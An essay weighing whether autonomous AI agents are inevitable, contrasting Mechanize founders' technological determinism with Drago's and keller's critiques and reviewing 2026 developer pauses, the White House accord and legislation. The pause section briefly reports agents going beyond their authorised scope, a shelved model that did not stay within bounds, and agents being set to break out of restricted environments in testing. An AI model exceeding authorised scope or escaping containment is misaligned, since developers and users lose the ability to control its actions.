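Using an AI that is not an agent loses almost nothing on tasks that need a single good answer, such as translation, forecasting, predicting a protein's structure and checking a contract for risks. It also loses little on tasks where a person wants to make the decision anyway, such as choosing a school or a medical treatment. The same is true of long projects in which decisions are rare and the work between them is slow, which include much of laboratory science and most large construction. The saving in labour may still be smaller than with an agent, because somebody has to carry out the AI's recommendations.

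The largest losses are in work with many quick decisions that depend on one another. A coding agent may make 200 tool calls to repair a program in 20 minutes. If a person spent 30 seconds considering and carrying out each one, the repair would take two hours. The person would also have to pay attention throughout, which removes most of the reason for using AI. The same problem arises in operating other software through its screen and in responding to a cyberattack in progress. A person can't approve each use of a car's brake, so driving requires either an agent or a human driver.

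## What it would mean for agents to be unavoidable

A country that didn't want self-driving cars could keep its human drivers. It would pay for them in wages, and perhaps in accidents, but it could do it. People who call agents unavoidable sometimes mean that no country could keep up such a refusal, and sometimes they mean something much weaker. It helps to separate three claims:

1. Somebody will build AI agents.
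2. The leading developers will make agents a central target.
3. No law, agreement or choice can prevent ever more autonomous agents from replacing human labour.

The first claim is already true, since anyone can install a coding agent. The second is true of the industry today and will probably stay true as long as the motives for building agents last. Neither gives much support to the third, because companies can't always sell what they want to sell. Oil companies wanted to keep selling leaded petrol for cars, but governments banned it.

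### The case for the third claim

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make the strongest case for the third claim in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that it is a false choice to pick between agents that take over whole jobs and tools that assist people, because someone will build the agents even if others decide not to.

The argument that agents are unavoidable begins with the history of invention. New technologies tend to appear soon after they become feasible, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.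 Societies that had no contact with each other have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found a state with irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that societies can easily refuse a technology only if something else works about as well for nearly the same price. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal, oil and gas. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Other attempts at control failed too. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

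Those who think agents are unavoidable argue that agents have no adequate substitute. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They apply the same reasoning to nearly every job and conclude that a country that refused full automation would fall far behind the others.

They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but they think humanity can't forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. All three are founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Their most detailed critic, Luke Drago, has an opposing stake as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work for individual people. These interests don't refute either side's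 argument, but they are reasons to check the history carefully.

### Do inventions arrive when they become feasible?

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, Héroult's process would still have made it cheap. By the same reasoning, one AI company that gave up agents would change little. But Hall and Héroult were both looking for a way to make aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their simultaneous discovery isn't evidence about what happens when governments forbid the search or nobody funds it. The historical record is also biased, because it omits most of the inventions people could have made but didn't.

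The GPT-4 example is partly circular. Barnett and colleagues use the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA to infer how much computing power was available, so the date when training became feasible depends on how much people had already chosen to spend on chips.

Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies have left known inventions unused. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draft animals, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. He adds that the AI industry itself grew out of decisions that weren't the most profitable ones available. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI started as a non-profit funded by donations.

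These cases refute the strong version of the premise, that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of what anyone chooses. They count less against a weaker version, which may be enough to support Mechanize's conclusion. The Aztecs could manage without carts until the Spanish arrived, since their neighbours had none either. A country that rejected agents now would have rivals using them from the start.

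Drago also argues that very few researchers can advance the most capable models, citing Meta's reported offer of more than a billion dollars to one of them. If so, a few hundred people could slow the field by choosing to work on something else. That was a fair point about 2025, but it weakens as AI takes over more of the research.

### Building a substitute

Barnett and colleagues' account of nuclear power is partly convincing, since countries that turned away from reactors did have other ways to generate electricity. But it treats the available substitutes as fixed. Drago's best reply is the history of solar and wind power, which for a long time couldn't compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments subsidised them, engineers improved them, and costs fell as production grew, until they could compete. Whether a society has a good substitute can therefore depend on what it funded twenty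 years earlier.

Drago wants similar investment in AI that helps people do their work. He expects this kind of AI to have more customers than full automation, which would give its developers faster feedback and help bring down costs. He also thinks the investment has to come soon, because people who lose their wages to automation will no longer be able to buy the alternative.

The comparison with energy has a weakness that Drago doesn't discuss. An AI assistant and an AI agent often run on the same model, so money spent on a better assistant can also produce a better agent, whereas a subsidy for solar panels doesn't make coal-fired power stations more efficient. To copy the success of solar power, a government would have to find improvements that help the assistant much more than the agent, such as software that makes an AI's reasoning easier for a person to check.

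Electricity is also the same product whatever generates it, whereas an AI tool, unlike an agent, leaves its user with work to do. This difference matters a great deal in driving but little in drug discovery, where a predictor such as Bengio's Scientist AI might serve instead of an agent. The premise that agents have no substitute holds only for some work, and a society could keep agents out of the rest without losing much.

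Drago's own proposals show that the third claim combines two ideas, building agents and replacing human labour. He proposes narrow tools, which he describes as "AlphaFold for everything", but also a model for each person that completes tasks and trades information on that person's behalf. Such a model would be an agent. He objects to AI that replaces human labour, which an agent needn't do. An agent that handled a plumber's bookings and invoices, for example, might leave the plumber with more time for plumbing and a higher income.

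### Bombs, clones and a thesis that is hard to test

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test of whether people can control a technology. The results are more mixed than they allow. The world did not avoid building the bomb, but for eighty years it has limited who owns it and how they use it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many others could have built them but haven't. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. The United States and Russia have far fewer than they did in the 1980s, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

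Agents might be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find. Training the most capable AI models similarly requires an enormous data centre, but anyone who steals the finished parameters can copy them as easily as encryption software. This suggests that limits on training would hold better than limits on models that have already leaked.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation, and that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. That's plausible, because a clone would need some twenty years to grow up. But the reply narrows the thesis to technologies that pay off quickly, and Drago objects that no evidence could then count against it. When a society gives up a technology, a determinist can say either that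 the technology offered no decisive advantage or that the society may still adopt it.

The objection is slightly too strong, because a determinist could repair the thesis by specifying in advance what would count as failure, such as a law keeping agents out of a certain job for twenty years even though they did it as well as people at half the cost. Barnett and colleagues set no such threshold and give no date for full automation, so their prediction, as stated, can't fail within the lifetime of anyone reading it.

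Drago also finds it odd that people who consider automation inevitable recruit staff to bring it about. Recruiting is consistent with their view, since they say openly that they want automation sooner. But if a few more engineers can bring it forward, its timing depends on what people choose.

### What "eventually" leaves open

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller, who believes technology shapes societies more than most people think, replies that a lot of water isn't at the bottom of anything. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been ice for over a million years.

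An agreement to restrict agents could be almost certain to collapse eventually and still give people a decade to prepare. Suppose it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It then has a 99.4% chance of collapsing within a century, but a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the yearly chance of collapse were 50%, it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of lasting ten years, and it probably wouldn't last three.

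How an unavoidable outcome comes about can matter as much as when it does. In keller's example, Britain was bound to lose its empire, but the United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and peacefully, and in India the change displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A correct prediction that all four would become independent would have left out nearly everything that mattered to the people living there.

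The claim that "agents will be built" is just as vague about how much they will do alone. It covers a coding agent that asks before each edit, a trading program with a cap on what it can buy, and a company with no employees. Mechanize's example of the cleaner with a vacuum and the humanoid robot omits everything in between, including the robot vacuum that cleans the floor after someone has cleared it. A law could allow all the intermediate cases and still require a person to sign an audit or approve an operation.

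Delay also has drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues hope that automation will bring medical cures to billions of people, and keller expects campaigns against self-driving cars to result in deaths. Both arguments are about whether to wait, so they assume that waiting is possible.

### What developers held back in 2026

Until recently, people argued about restraint in AI mostly by analogy with other technologies. In the second half of 2026, the leading companies provided some direct evidence of it after several incidents in which agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a release. OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training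 with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times also covered the end of the pause in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
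| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Of the cases in the table, GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a developer giving something up. OpenAI dropped this version, which didn't reliably stay within the scope the company had authorised in internal tests. But OpenAI carried on with the series, and its researchers were soon discussing the ideas behind another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

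In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that each company could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but that competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles to slowing down together.

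The delay to Anthropic's pretraining became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, which is close to the opposite of Mechanize's view. But he agrees with Mechanize on abandonment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

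Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every four months, as they have recently, stopping all progress for six weeks would leave them roughly a fifth shorter than otherwise. The real effect should be smaller. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. But the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, which could slow it for longer than the delay itself.

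Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful of the exercise. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, in its IPO documents, and it released two new models on 9 November. Even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise.

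In the same essay, Amodei described an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new leading model to make later ones more capable. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. A legal wait would address the problem of careful companies losing ground to careless ones, at least within the United States. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticizes Anthropic's wider strategy, arguing that the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself.

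### An accord without a brake

The American government's main response so far is a one-page agreement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on the models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reads the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, names no auditors and gives no agency the job of supervising it.

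None of the four layers requires a company to slow down or to make its agents less autonomous. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* observes that some of the signatories spent September asking for binding rules and then agreed to less. The accord is therefore weak evidence about restraint. If the companies keep to it, they will show that they can inspect their agents, which they also need to do to sell them.

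Some pressure has come through existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies. It also describes a new "Super Intelligence Force", which is considering how current liability law applies to those companies. Liability could make firms more cautious about what they let agents do, even if agents remain legal.

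New legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this might change when the Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist. The most ambitious proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the bill passed and stayed in force, developers would have to abandon AI too powerful for people to control, but a coding agent that fixes a shop's discounts would presumably remain legal.

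### Delay and abandonment

In 2026, two of the leading developers held back training or releases for weeks at a time, though no law required it. These pauses disprove the crudest version of the inevitability argument, that competition prevents any company from ever stopping.

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic aren't evidence that anyone could give agents up, because neither company tried to. OpenAI spent part of its September pause having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found, then resumed training with internet access blocked. Anthropic postponed its next model to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Both companies were removing obstacles to building more capable agents. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that they kept releasing their most advanced models and said they meant to slow the work,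 not end it.

The fact that no one has tried abandonment doesn't show that it is impossible either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disputes Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

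Lifland and Amodei differ most over how much time safety requires. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, apart from rare exceptions, so American companies would lose their lead if they alone slowed down for much longer than that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. Nothing American companies did in 2026 tested whether China would sign such an agreement or whether inspectors could enforce it.

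The record is also very short. Barnett and colleagues think a whole generation without human cloning is weak evidence about whether people can resist a tempting technology. By that standard, four months of pauses in AI training can't settle the question either way.
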